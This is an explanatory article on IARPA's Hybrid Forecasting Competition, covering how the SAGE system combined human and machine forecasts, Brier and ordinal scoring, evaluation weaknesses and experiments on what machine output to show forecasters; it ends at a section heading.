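# What government human–machine forecasting tournaments show about human oversight of AI predictions

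## The tournaments, the machine forecasts and the scoring

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. Between 2017 and 2020, IARPA paid university and company teams to build systems in which people and statistical models forecast world events together, and it compared those systems with people who forecast without machine help. A hybrid forecast combines human judgments with the output of a machine model. The questions resembled those that reach intelligence analysts, such as who would win an election, how many people an armed group would kill in a given month, or what the price of oil would be on a given day.

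The competition was a forecasting tournament, in which all participants answer the same questions with numerical probabilities and a formula scores each probability once the outcome is known. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* why the numbers are necessary. A commentator who warns that something "might happen" could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and can defend the warning whatever follows. A forecasting question removes that defense because it has fixed answer options, a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. In one question from 2019, forecasters had to predict the November price of gasoline in Nairobi, and the organizers specified beforehand which public database would settle it.

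### From crowds to hybrids

IARPA had already run a large tournament with only human forecasters in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE), which lasted from 2010 to 2015. ACE funded research teams to find better ways of collecting many people's probabilities and combining them into a single forecast, the aggregate. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. On more than 200 questions between 2011 and 2013, its best method was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That method outperformed the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

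The project trained its forecasters to avoid common biases, had them work in teams, and each year moved the top 2% into elite groups of "superforecasters". Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruitment, training and collaborative work with gains of roughly 10% each, and statistics with about 35%. Part of the statistical gain came from extremizing, which moves the aggregate closer to 0 or 1 because a plain average is too cautious. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence and each arrives at 70%, the average is 70%, but someone who held all ten pieces would be surer than that.

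In February 2016, Seth Goldstein, who managed the new program, explained to prospective bidders why it would add machines to a method that already worked well. A major reason in his slides, Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers' Day*, was the number of questions. IARPA planned to ask 350 to 500 a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so teams would have to use human attention sparingly and let machines do some of the work. The government already had machine forecasting systems, including one from the Defense Department that produced monthly country-level forecasts of insurgency, rebellion and similar unrest with about 80% accuracy. But most methods used either people or machines, and Goldstein saw little research on how the two should interact.

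The use of forecasts depended on more than their accuracy. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about ACE and a prediction market on the government's classified network for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. The interviewees said analysts cited output from these platforms in roughly two finished intelligence reports a year. Sixty percent of interviewees named bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, and 56% named a lack of interest in probability estimates. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or lack of transparency. A tournament victory is therefore rather weak evidence that an organization will act on the forecasts, even though it is good evidence that they are accurate.

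### The teams and the trials

IARPA announced the competition in August 2017 with three research teams. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists their members. HRL Laboratories, a research company, led the first team, whose partners included Harvard and MIT and whose system was called MATRICS. On the second team, Raytheon's subsidiary BBN Technologies had a $14.5 million contract for a system that would offer forecasters search tools, alerts and machine reasoning, and would give more weight to people with good track records (Raytheon, 2018). The University of Southern California (USC) led the third team, which built SAGE, short for Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, tested the systems with Good Judgment Inc. and the software company Cultivate Labs.

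According to *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024), MATRICS and SAGE both gave people machine guidance before they forecast, then combined human and machine forecasts at the end. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page about the completed program does not list HRL among the prime performers, and Mesch (2020), in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, names only USC and Raytheon BBN as finalists.

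The first of two trials ran from March 7 to September 7, 2018. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) reports that volunteers and paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered more than 150 questions. The second trial, which was much larger, ran from April to November 2019. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) counts 398 questions and 1,085 forecasters: 547 used SAGE, and 538 formed a control group that saw neither data charts nor machine forecasts. SAGE's best official method beat the best control method by about 10%. These two papers are the fullest descriptions of the trials, and both were written by people who worked on SAGE, one of the competitors.

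IARPA also ran two contests for the public alongside the trials. The 2018 contest, IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, offered $200,000 in prizes. Entrants received largely the same questions as the research teams and the same stream of human forecasts, from which they tried to produce more accurate forecasts. In a statement that accompanied ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018), Goldstein called the contest a first attempt to find out whether hobbyists could compete with well-funded researchers. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2* followed in May 2019, with $250,000 in prizes and 304 scored questions. Its entrants could choose whether to combine human judgments with computer models, whereas the research teams had to combine them.

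### Two rules and a typology

Goldstein's slides contained two rules that limited what the competition could find. Every method had to use human forecasters or human-based forecasts, because in the intelligence community the analyst would "always be in the loop", and machine models without people were out of scope. Goldstein warned bidders that the formal solicitation would supersede the briefing, but all three teams built systems that included people.

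The competition was designed on the premise that people were needed, so no team could win by showing otherwise. The USC team did score some machine forecasts separately, which allows a comparison of people with machines alone, but only with the machines of that time and only on questions that suited them. The requirement to keep people "in the loop" was also minimal, since a team could meet it by feeding human probabilities into a formula, without anyone having to approve the output.

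Goldstein also described three types of hybrid. A between-question hybrid assigns each question to either people or machines. To forecast changes of national leadership, for example, it might average expert predictions for partly democratic countries and use a base-rate model (the historical frequency of such changes) for autocracies. In a within-question hybrid, people and machines forecast the same question and a rule combines their numbers, for example by taking a weighted average of economists' inflation forecasts and a statistical projection. A composite hybrid combines the two approaches. Analysts might forecast one type of question after seeing a model's estimate, while automated traders bet against people in a prediction market on another type.

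This partly conflicts with Goldstein's list of out-of-scope work, which included "simple ensemble methods", because a weighted average of two forecasts is a very simple ensemble. Presumably IARPA wanted teams to study how people and machines interact, not only how to combine their forecasts. ACE's aggregation methods did not count as hybrid either, because they used no machine data, although computers did the aggregating. SAGE fits the composite category best. Its users saw machine forecasts on some questions but not others, and its algorithms then combined human and machine forecasts.

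### What the machines were

The machine forecasts that people saw came mostly from time-series models, which project a series of past values forward. The main one was ARIMA, short for "autoregressive integrated moving average". "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts the next value from the last few values. "Integrated" means that, if a series drifts up or down, the model works with the changes from one period to the next and then adds them back up. "Moving average" means that the model corrects its prediction using its own recent errors. An automated procedure chose how many past values and errors to use, and how many times to replace the series with its period-to-period changes.

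SAGE also used exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives steadily less weight to older ones. More elaborate methods did not do better. The USC team's best time-series model averaged an ARIMA forecast with an exponential smoothing forecast, and it clearly beat a recurrent neural network.

According to Beger and Ward, who built the forecasting module, the software matched the wording of a question against known templates and retrieved the corresponding data series. It then worked out how far ahead to forecast, fitted a model, and converted the projection into a probability for each answer option. In an invented example, the model projects an oil price of $76 with a standard deviation of $4, and the answer options are below $70, $70–74, $74–78, $78–82 and above $82. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the options receive about 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and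 7%.

This procedure doesn't use news, so an announcement of production cuts would affect the forecast only after it had moved the price. The method also needs a suitable data series, and in the second trial Benjamin and colleagues had ARIMA forecasts for only 177 of the 398 questions. Problems with the data did more damage than problems with the models. In the first trial, for instance, a change at the source of the influenza counts stopped the charts from updating.

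The rules also limited the machine forecasts. A team could repair bugs, but it could not choose data or tune a model by hand for a particular question, and it sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the questions went live. Benjamin and colleagues caution that their results might not apply to more stable settings with highly developed models. That seems right, and it suggests treating the machine forecasts' accuracy as a minimum for what statistical models could have achieved, even in 2019.

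The machine forecasts given to people in IARPA's trials were certainly far weaker than those machines can produce now, and their weaknesses were easy to name. A language-model forecaster is an AI system built on a large language model that researches a question and states probabilities, whether or not a tidy data series exists. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents one whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used test.

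### The Brier score

The main measure of accuracy in all of these contests was the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome. For each answer option *i*, let *f* be the forecast probability and let *o* be 1 if the option turned out correct and 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Suppose someone gives 80% to "yes" and 20% to "no". Their score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if the event happens and 0.8² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 if it doesn't. With a forecast of 90% for "yes", the scores would be 0.02 and 1.62. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.50 either way.

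Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.42. Reporting 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.50, the same as for reporting 50%, because the large penalty when the forecast is wrong outweighs the small gain when it is right.

Some publications count only the "yes" term, which halves every number. On the full scale, Goldstein put ACE's score at about 0.15, which corresponds to giving an average probability of around 72% to the outcomes that happened. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are harder than others, and because guessing evenly gives a higher score when a question has more answer options. With five options, it gives a score of 0.80.

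The organizers scored forecasts on each question every day and averaged the scores over the days the question was open, so being accurate earlier improved a forecaster's score. A forecaster who stays at 50% for five days and then moves to 90% for the last five scores 0.26 if the event happens.

When the answers come in order, as price brackets do, the plain formula gives the same score to a forecast that misses by one bracket as to one that misses by three. For such questions, the competition used an ordinal version, which Beger and Ward explain with four ordered options, A to D. The scorer splits the options at each possible cut: A against BCD, AB against CD, and ABC against D. Each split is a yes/no question with its own Brier score, and the final score is the average of the three. The table shows how a forecaster who puts 100% on one bracket scores when the right answer is A.

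| Bracket given 100% | Plain Brier score | Ordinal Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 1.33 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

A forecaster who chose B got only the first split wrong, because A and B fall on the same side of the other two. A forecaster who chose D got all three wrong.

This mattered because 154 of the 398 questions in the second trial had ordered answers. Time-series models spread their probability over neighboring brackets, and ordinal scoring gives some credit for that. But it also lowers scores in general. In the oil example above, if the price lands in the $78–82 bracket, the model's plain score is 0.79 and its ordinal score is 0.29. An even guess across the five brackets would score 0.80 and 0.30. The model's ordinal score looks much better than its plain score, but under both methods the model is only 0.01 better than an even guess.

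### Three roles for a person

"Human in the loop" can describe quite different jobs, and results about one need not hold for the others. A person can be one input among many, giving a probability that is combined with other people's and the machine's. A person can be an advice-taker, who sees the machine forecast and then makes their own, giving the machine's as much weight as they see fit. Or a person can be an overseer, who can override the machine forecast by replacing or changing it, and whose number is final.

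These roles differ in how much a person's judgment, good or bad, affects the final forecast. Suppose a machine forecasts 80% and a person thinks 40%. If the person's forecast is one of ten equally weighted inputs and the other nine are 80%, the aggregate is 76%. If the person treats the machine's forecast as advice and gives it a quarter of the weight, the final forecast is 50%. If the person is an overseer and overrides the machine, it is 40%.

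| Arrangement | Resulting forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| One input among ten | 76% | 0.12 | 1.16 |
| Adviser-taker's own forecast | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Override | 40% | 0.72 | 0.32 |

A person who overrides a forecast can improve or worsen it much more than a person whose opinion is one of many in an aggregate. Aggregation therefore limits both the harm from a poor forecaster and the benefit from a good one.

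The competition tested the first two roles together. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, treat SAGE's users as people taking advice, free to follow the machine or ignore it. An algorithm then weighted and combined the users' forecasts and the machine's own to produce the team's official forecast. No forecaster could replace that official forecast with another, so the trials did not directly test a human overseer.

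## Testing whether a hybrid beats people alone

The second trial compared SAGE's 547 forecasters with a control group of 538 on the same 398 questions, and the testers scored each group's aggregate forecasts. Goldstein's slides had specified in advance a human-only crowd like ACE's as the benchmark. A hybrid therefore had to beat the best-known way of using people without machines, which is much harder than beating the plain average of an untrained group.

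Both crowds came from the same pool of Mechanical Turk workers. According to Benjamin and colleagues, SAGE's forecasters earned $20 for each week in which they made at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes of $50 to $200. Questions stayed open for 87 days on average. The SAGE group made 73,293 forecasts, or roughly 184 per question, and the control group made 79,611, or roughly 200 per question.

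### The official result

Each team had 40 official submission slots and up to 60 experimental ones. A slot held one complete method for turning human and machine inputs into a forecast, and it had to deliver a forecast for every open question every day. Ten of the official slots were locked for the season, and the team could adjust important settings in the other 30. The experimental slots were for riskier ideas. A slot that produced nothing at all on a question received the score for an even guess. The control side had the same number of slots for its own aggregation methods.

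The published comparison takes the best slot on each side.

| | Best official method | Best experimental method |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.3398 | 0.3325 |
| SAGE | 0.3065 | 0.3052 |
| SAGE's advantage | 0.0333 (9.8%) | 0.0273 (8.2%) |

IARPA summarizes the program's result as a "10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline", which matches the official column. This means that SAGE's Brier score was about 10% lower, not that it got ten more questions right in every hundred. To illustrate the size of the gain, on a yes/no question, a forecaster who gives 59% to the outcome that happens scores about 0.34, and one who gives it 61% scores about 0.30. This is only an illustration because the real questions had varying numbers of options.

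Benjamin and colleagues also express the official gap as a Cohen's *d* of 0.126. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which here presumably measures how much scores varied from question to question. The gap was about an eighth of a standard deviation, and by the usual convention even 0.2 is considered small.

They report no confidence interval or significance test for the gap, but the two figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.26, which allows a rough calculation. If the two methods' scores on a question were unrelated, the gap would be 1.8 times its standard error (the amount by which chance would typically move it), slightly short of the usual threshold of 2. The scores are probably correlated, because a question that is hard for one crowd is usually hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.8, the gap would be 4 standard errors.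 Chance in the selection of questions therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and several questions about related prices would not be.

### Where the gain came from

Benjamin and colleagues used backcasting to investigate which parts of the system produced its overall 10% gain. After the season, they reran the aggregation with different components and scored the results against the known outcomes. The reruns went step by step from the best official control method to SAGE's best official method.

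| Whose forecasts | Aggregation method | Machine forecasts in the formula | Gain over best control | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Control's best | No | 0 | 0% |
| Control | SAGE's | No | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE | SAGE's | No | 0.032 | 97% |
| Control and SAGE | SAGE's | Yes | 0.0333 | 100% |

The first 31% came from a better formula for combining people's forecasts, not from machine forecasts, and the control side could have used the same formula. In retrospect, the researchers thought the formula was distinctive because it extremized less, especially early in the season.

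The table counts whatever forecasters learned from model forecasts and data charts as a human contribution, so the 3% in the last row does not measure the machines' whole share of the gain. Of SAGE's 547 forecasters, 357 belonged to groups that could see model forecasts. The other 190 could see charts of past data for the 177 questions that had such charts. Whatever either group learned was already in their own forecasts when those entered the formula.

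An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people alone would give an event 60%, the model gives it 80%, and people who see the model's forecast give it 70%. The formula then gives the model a tenth of the weight, which makes the final forecast 71%. If the event happens, people alone would score 0.32, people who saw the model's forecast score 0.18, and the final forecast scores 0.168. The last step accounts for only 8% of the improvement, even though the entire improvement came from the model.

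Crediting the machines with the whole middle step would be equally wrong, because that step also doubled the number of forecasters and added people who had worked on a different website with different information. The average SAGE user was no more accurate than the average control forecaster, so some of the improvement may have come from a larger and more varied crowd. The backcasts can't separate this effect from the machines' contribution.

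A separate analysis by Benjamin and colleagues is more informative about the machines. It covers only the questions for which their strongest model was available. That model was an ensemble that drew on ARIMA, a small neural network and a method that had placed second in a well-known time-series competition. Aggregates from people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than those from people who could not. Adding model forecasts at the aggregation stage improved scores by 2–3%. No single stage had a statistically significant effect.

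The 6% is probably the best estimate of how much showing people a machine forecast helped the crowd. SAGE randomly assigned its users to display groups on a single platform. If the people without model forecasts were its charts-only group, as seems likely, the estimate avoids most of the problems of comparing SAGE with the control.

The 2–3% and the 3% in the backcasts have different bases. The last backcasting step accounted for 3% of the gap, which is about 0.3% of the Brier score. An improvement of 2–3% on fewer than half of the questions would be roughly 1% over all of them, about three times as much. The size of the crowd may explain part of the difference, because a model has less to add when the formula already includes forecasts from more than a thousand people. When the researchers randomly deleted forecasters to imitate a smaller crowd, the models protected the aggregate against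 the loss of accuracy.

Machine forecasts probably helped, mostly by influencing the people who saw them, but the trial did not establish the effect of any one step. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Benjamin and colleagues draw in their discussion, where they call the inclusion of machine models "key to improving accuracy".

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The control group used a different platform, run by the testers. SAGE's platform included a tool for finding news, a training course and a question ranking tailored to each user, and features like these can matter as much as a forecast. Within SAGE, for instance, people who received the tailored ranking eventually scored about 7% better than those who received a standard one. To measure what the machine forecast contributes, an evaluator should keep everyone on one platform and vary only the forecast.

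Under Goldstein's plan, the teams were also to receive the control group's forecasts as they arrived, and SAGE's best official method used them alongside its own. The 10% gain is therefore the advantage of up to 1,085 people with machines over 538 people without them. Using the control group's forecasts is a legitimate way to build a forecasting system, but a system that can use everything in the benchmark should rarely do much worse than it. A backcast in which SAGE relied only on its own forecasters would have been a fairer test, but Benjamin and colleagues report none.

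Choosing the best of many slots also introduces bias, because the top score partly reflects luck. If 40 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 0.005, independently of the others, the best would look about 0.011 better than it really was, a third of the official gap. The actual bias was surely smaller, because a team's slots used much the same inputs and tended to be lucky or unlucky together. The control side also reported its best slot, which cancels some of the bias. Even so, a result from one locked slot, named before the season began, would have been stronger evidence than the best of 40. The paper doesn't say whether the winning slot was locked.

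### Whether the hybrid beat the machine

The trial's largest gap is that it has no machine-only score across all 398 questions. Goldstein's slides had listed machine models without people as out of scope, and SAGE had no good model for many questions. The testers could still have calculated a score, because the rule that filled empty slots with an even guess would have let them score a machine on every question, including the ones it couldn't answer.

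Benjamin and colleagues compare people and machines on 153 questions for which all of the models had forecasts. ARIMA and the average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing both beat a simple average of the human forecasts. Both came slightly behind the best aggregate of people who had seen no model output, partly because the models made a small number of very bad forecasts. The machines and the crowd also tended to do badly on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. This is promising for a hybrid, because a combination gains most when its parts err on different questions. But the comparison doesn't include the full hybrid's score on the same 153 questions, so it can't show whether the hybrid beat the better of its two parts.

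In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed forecasts on 52 yes/no questions from the second trial, made by 111 SAGE forecasters who had seen no model output. They converted each probability to a yes or a no and applied a rule in which one person and the machine answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This hybrid was right about 10 percentage points more often than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% fewer human answers, but it was right less often than the machine alone.

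The arithmetic makes this result unsurprising. Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *m* the probability that the machine is right, and assume that their errors are independent. Then

accuracy of the rule = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases in which the machine is wrong and both people are right, and the third covers cases in which the first person is wrong but the machine and the second person are right. If people are right 65% of the time and the machine 80%, the rule is right 79% of the time and a three-person majority 72%. The hybrid beats the people, but the machine alone does slightly better. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 72%, the rule is right 79% of the time, which is better than the machine and slightly better than the majority's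 78%. So a hybrid of this kind can beat both the people and the machine, but only when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

Berger and colleagues found that the hybrid beat the human majority but did worse than the machine in all six of their datasets, which also covered skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and criminal rearrest. They cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that combinations of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone.

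The result for the forecasting trial counts right and wrong answers and ignores how confident each forecast was, so it can't be compared directly with the Brier scores. The analysis also used the model that had performed best in the competition, which was known only afterward. The human benchmark was weak too. The model beat small groups of people with equal votes, but in the 153-question comparison it came slightly behind a well-weighted aggregate of a whole crowd. Whether "people alone" beat the machine in this trial seems to depend on how many people there were and how well a formula combined their forecasts. The smaller group is the more realistic benchmark for human oversight, because few organizations can assemble a weighted crowd for every AI forecast.

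### The other teams' results

All of the detailed evidence comes from SAGE. Mesch, writing for USC, reports that SAGE was more accurate in 2019 than "two competing systems", but doesn't name them or give scores. A search found no published trial scores from Raytheon BBN or HRL. HRL's researchers did describe their system in a five-page conference paper, *MATRICS* (Huber, Johnson and colleagues, 2019).

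The 10% is the winning team's result, and a reader can't tell whether the other hybrids also beat the control group, which limits what the figure can support. If they did, the trial would be decent evidence that adding machines to a crowd helps in general. Otherwise, it would show that one well-built system helped, and that the details of the system matter more than whether it is a hybrid.

### The four comparisons a test needs

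To avoid these problems, an evaluator should score four methods on the same questions, on the same days and with the same formula.

| Method | What it reveals beside the full hybrid | Evidence from the second trial |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Whether the machine adds anything | Yes, but on another platform and with half as many people |
| Machine alone | Whether people add anything | Only on 153 questions, with no hybrid score beside it |
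| Simple average of the two | Whether the rest of the system does more than basic arithmetic | No published score |
| Full hybrid | | Yes, as the best of 40 slots |

The simple average belongs in the comparison because it is easy to compute and hard to beat. Goldstein's slides cite work by Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues on US presidential elections from 1992 to 2008. A simple average of polls, economic models and expert predictions reduced the error in forecasting the popular vote by about 40% compared with a typical single component.

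There is a mathematical reason for this. For a yes/no question on which a person says *p* and a machine says *q*,

score of the average = average of the two scores − (*p* − *q*)²/2

If the person says 60%, the machine says 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.32 and 0.08, with a midpoint of 0.20. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.18, which is better than the midpoint by 0.02. The averaged forecast beats the midpoint whenever the two disagree, whichever of them is closer to the truth. A hybrid therefore beats people alone whenever the machine is about as good as they are or better, even if nobody has carefully designed how they interact. In this example, the averaged forecast still scores much worse than the machine's 0.08.

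A hybrid with a good machine can beat people alone even if the people make its forecasts worse. Suppose a test gave error scores of 0.34 for people, 0.28 for the machine, 0.29 for the simple average of the two and 0.29 for the full hybrid. Reporting only the scores for people and the full hybrid would show a 15% improvement, but hide the fact that adding people made the machine's forecasts worse. If the machine had instead scored 0.33, with the other scores unchanged, adding people would have improved its forecasts, but the training, displays and weighting formulas would have added nothing beyond the simple average.

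These comparisons need human forecasts from two randomly assigned groups of equal size on the same platform. One group should forecast without the machine, and the other should use the full system. The first group's forecasts serve as the people-alone benchmark and as the human half of the simple average. Forecasts from people who have seen the machine's number can't do either, because they already partly reflect that number, and averaging them with it would count the machine twice. The evaluator should choose each method before the first question opens and afterward publish the scores for each question, so that others can calculate how much of the difference might be luck.

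## Choosing what machine output to show people

Anyone building a hybrid forecasting system has to decide what to show the forecaster. IARPA's trials tested four displays: the question alone, a chart of past data, the chart with a machine forecast added, and a machine forecast that people could adjust. Most of the results below score individual forecasts rather than aggregates, so they are most relevant to organizations where one person reads a machine's output and then decides.

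In the first trial, as Abeliuk and colleagues describe it, the chart group saw a line chart of past values with no summary statistics. The forecast group saw the same chart with a green line for the model's prediction and a shaded band for its 95% confidence interval. They also saw the model's probability for each answer option.

### The first trial

The SAGE team assigned each new forecaster to one of three groups: no chart, chart only, or chart and machine forecast. The first forecasters were volunteers, but they were less active than the organizers had hoped, so paid workers from Mechanical Turk joined eight weeks into the trial. Beger and Ward analyzed 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions. The paid workers made 80% of those forecasts.

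Volunteers had an average Brier score of 0.32, the machine 0.39 and paid workers 0.43. On a yes/no question, these scores correspond to giving probabilities of 60%, 56% and 54% to the outcome that happened. The machine's lead over the paid workers is misleading because the machine forecast on only 49 of the questions. On those 49, it was no more accurate than the people it was supposed to help. Among people who saw no chart, paid workers also averaged 0.39 and volunteers averaged 0.28.

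The volunteers were an unusual group. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that 1,939 people completed a set of psychological tests that took 51 minutes on average, and only 559 of them went on to forecast. People who do this without pay are presumably more interested in world events than most. The displays also had little to do with the volunteers' lead. On questions with no data to show, volunteers in the no-chart group scored 0.31 and paid workers in that group scored 0.45.

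The scores by group seem to favor showing people a chart and hiding the machine forecast.

| Average Brier score | No chart | Chart only | Chart and machine forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Paid workers | 0.44 | (none assigned) | 0.43 |

Beger and Ward also ran a regression that adjusted for forecaster and question type. The effects were in the same direction: seeing a chart helped slightly, and seeing a machine forecast hurt slightly. All the factors in the regression together explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

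### Group differences without a display

Each group is named for what its members could see when the system had data for a question. It had none for 101 of the 156 questions, so all three groups saw the same screen on those. These questions serve as a control, because a difference between the groups on them can't come from a chart or forecast that nobody saw.

| Volunteers' average Brier score | No-chart group | Chart group | Chart-and-forecast group |
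|---|---|---|---|
| 101 questions with nothing to display | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 49 questions with a chart and a forecast | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The chart group beat the no-chart group by 0.05 both on questions with charts and on questions without them, so subtracting one gap from the other gives a chart effect of zero. The chart-and-forecast group trailed the no-chart group by 0.07 on questions with nothing to display and by 0.04 on questions with something to display. The same subtraction shows that seeing the chart and forecast improved scores by 0.03. For paid workers, the improvement was 0.01.

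These improvements are too small to distinguish from rounding error and chance. But the subtraction removes most of the evidence that the machine forecast did harm. The regression has the same problem because it had a term for volunteers but none for a person's group. Its estimate of the chart's effect therefore includes an advantage that the chart group had everywhere.

The subtraction is valid only if a display has no effect on other questions. Beger and Ward consider the possibility that charts taught people to think about historical baselines, which helped them on other questions too. Two of their findings don't fit this. People who saw charts together with machine forecasts showed no such benefit on other questions. And within the chart group, people who had forecast only a few times, and so had seen fewer charts, did as well on questions without charts as people who had forecast often.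 Beger and Ward conclude that the chart group clearly did better but that the reason is unclear.

One possible explanation is chance in the assignment. Another is that volunteers chose which questions to answer, and when. Himmelstein and colleagues found that forecasts became steadily more accurate as the deadline approached, so a group that forecast later would get a better average without being more skilled. Among volunteers who made at least five forecasts, the average person answered 14 questions, with a standard deviation of 26, so a small number of people probably produced a large share of the forecasts. The averages therefore rest on much less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated forecasts would provide.

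Two other problems affect any conclusion about the displays. The team assigned no paid workers to the chart-only group, so no one can check its result on a different population. The software also had faults, especially early on. Some charts showed outdated or wrongly totaled data, and some machine forecasts were missing or bad. Beger and Ward could not reconstruct exactly what each person saw on a given day, so the results for people shown machine forecasts mix sound forecasts with faulty ones.

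### A display with the wrong data

One of the clearest faults involved a question about how much crude oil Iraq would produce in May 2018. OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, published the official figures in monthly PDF reports that software could not easily read, so the system used another source. That source put Iraq's production in the wrong answer bracket, which made both the chart and the machine forecast misleading.

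| Forecaster | What they saw | Average Brier score | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Wrong chart | 0.07 | 5 |
| Volunteers | Neither | 0.11 | 5 |
| Paid workers | Wrong chart and forecast | 0.18 | 87 |
| Machine | | 0.25 | 14 |
| Paid workers | Neither | 0.35 | 23 |
| Volunteers | Wrong chart and forecast | 0.45 | 21 |

Volunteers who saw the bad forecast did worse than those who saw nothing extra, scoring 0.45 against 0.11. But paid workers who saw the same forecast did better than those who didn't, by 0.18 to 0.35, and the best score came from volunteers who had seen the wrong chart. Trust in a faulty machine therefore does not seem to be enough to explain the results.

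The volunteers' score of 0.45 is also hard to explain as trust in the machine. A weighted average of two forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the worse of the two. If the volunteers had started with forecasts like the no-chart group's, which scored about 0.11, and then moved toward the machine's, which scored 0.25, they should have ended at 0.25 or better. Some of them may have forecast on days when the machine was worse than its average. It seems at least as likely that their own forecasts were poor.

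Each of the two best averages comes from only five forecasts, possibly made by fewer than five people, since anyone could update their forecast. If one of the five forecasts in the no-chart group had scored 1.00 and the others 0.11, the average would have been 0.29. Beger and Ward found that the volunteers who saw only the wrong chart did significantly better than the machine, the paid workers who saw neither and the volunteers who saw both, but I would not base a display policy on five forecasts, even with a statistically significant result.

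There was no sign of harm either on a second question with faulty data, about how many conflict events a news-based database called ICEWS would record for the Palestinian territories in March 2018. Volunteers who saw the faulty chart and forecast averaged 1.11, the same as those who saw neither. Volunteers who saw only the chart averaged 0.92, and the machine averaged 1.00, but the chart-only volunteers' average was not statistically significantly different from the others'.

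Beger and Ward also looked at the opposite case, ten questions on which the machine beat every group of people. The machine scored 55% better than the average across groups on these questions. Volunteers who could see its forecast scored 24% worse than that average, while volunteers with no chart scored 13% better. Moving toward a more accurate forecast can't worsen a person's score, so following the machine can't explain this result. The volunteers in the forecast group probably made worse forecasts to begin with and didn't move far enough to make up for it. These groups were small too, with 40 volunteers in the forecast group, 20 in the chart group and 8 in the no-chart group.

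### The second trial

The second trial was better suited to comparing displays. All of its forecasters were paid workers, and SAGE users were randomly assigned to see charts only (190 people), charts and an ARIMA forecast (158), or a forecast they could adjust (199). Because the control group used a separate platform, researchers can compare SAGE's displays with one another but can't isolate the effect of a chart.

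Benjamin and colleagues standardized the scores so that hard questions would not distort the comparison. They subtracted the question's average score from each forecast's score and divided the result by the question's standard deviation. A standardized score of zero is average for that question, and a negative score is better than average. If scores on a question averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a forecast that scored 0.30 would have a standardized score of −0.4.

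| What people could see | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (control group) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Chart | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Chart and machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Chart and adjustable forecast | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The best quarter of forecasters matched or beat the 25th-percentile score. The control group, which had none of SAGE's displays, had the best mean and median, so the displays did not help average forecasters. The chart-only group was the worst in all three columns, though it had been the best in the first trial. Charts may have been unhelpful to paid workers, or the control platform may have been easier to use.

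Within SAGE, adding a machine forecast to the chart improved the median score by 0.042 and the mean by 0.012. With the example's standard deviation of 0.25, an improvement of 0.042 equals about 0.01 on the Brier scale. The table covers all 398 questions, but only 177 had a chart or an ARIMA forecast. If the displays had no effect on the other questions, they improved the mean by about 0.027 on those 177, which is still very small.

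### Whether skilled forecasters gain more

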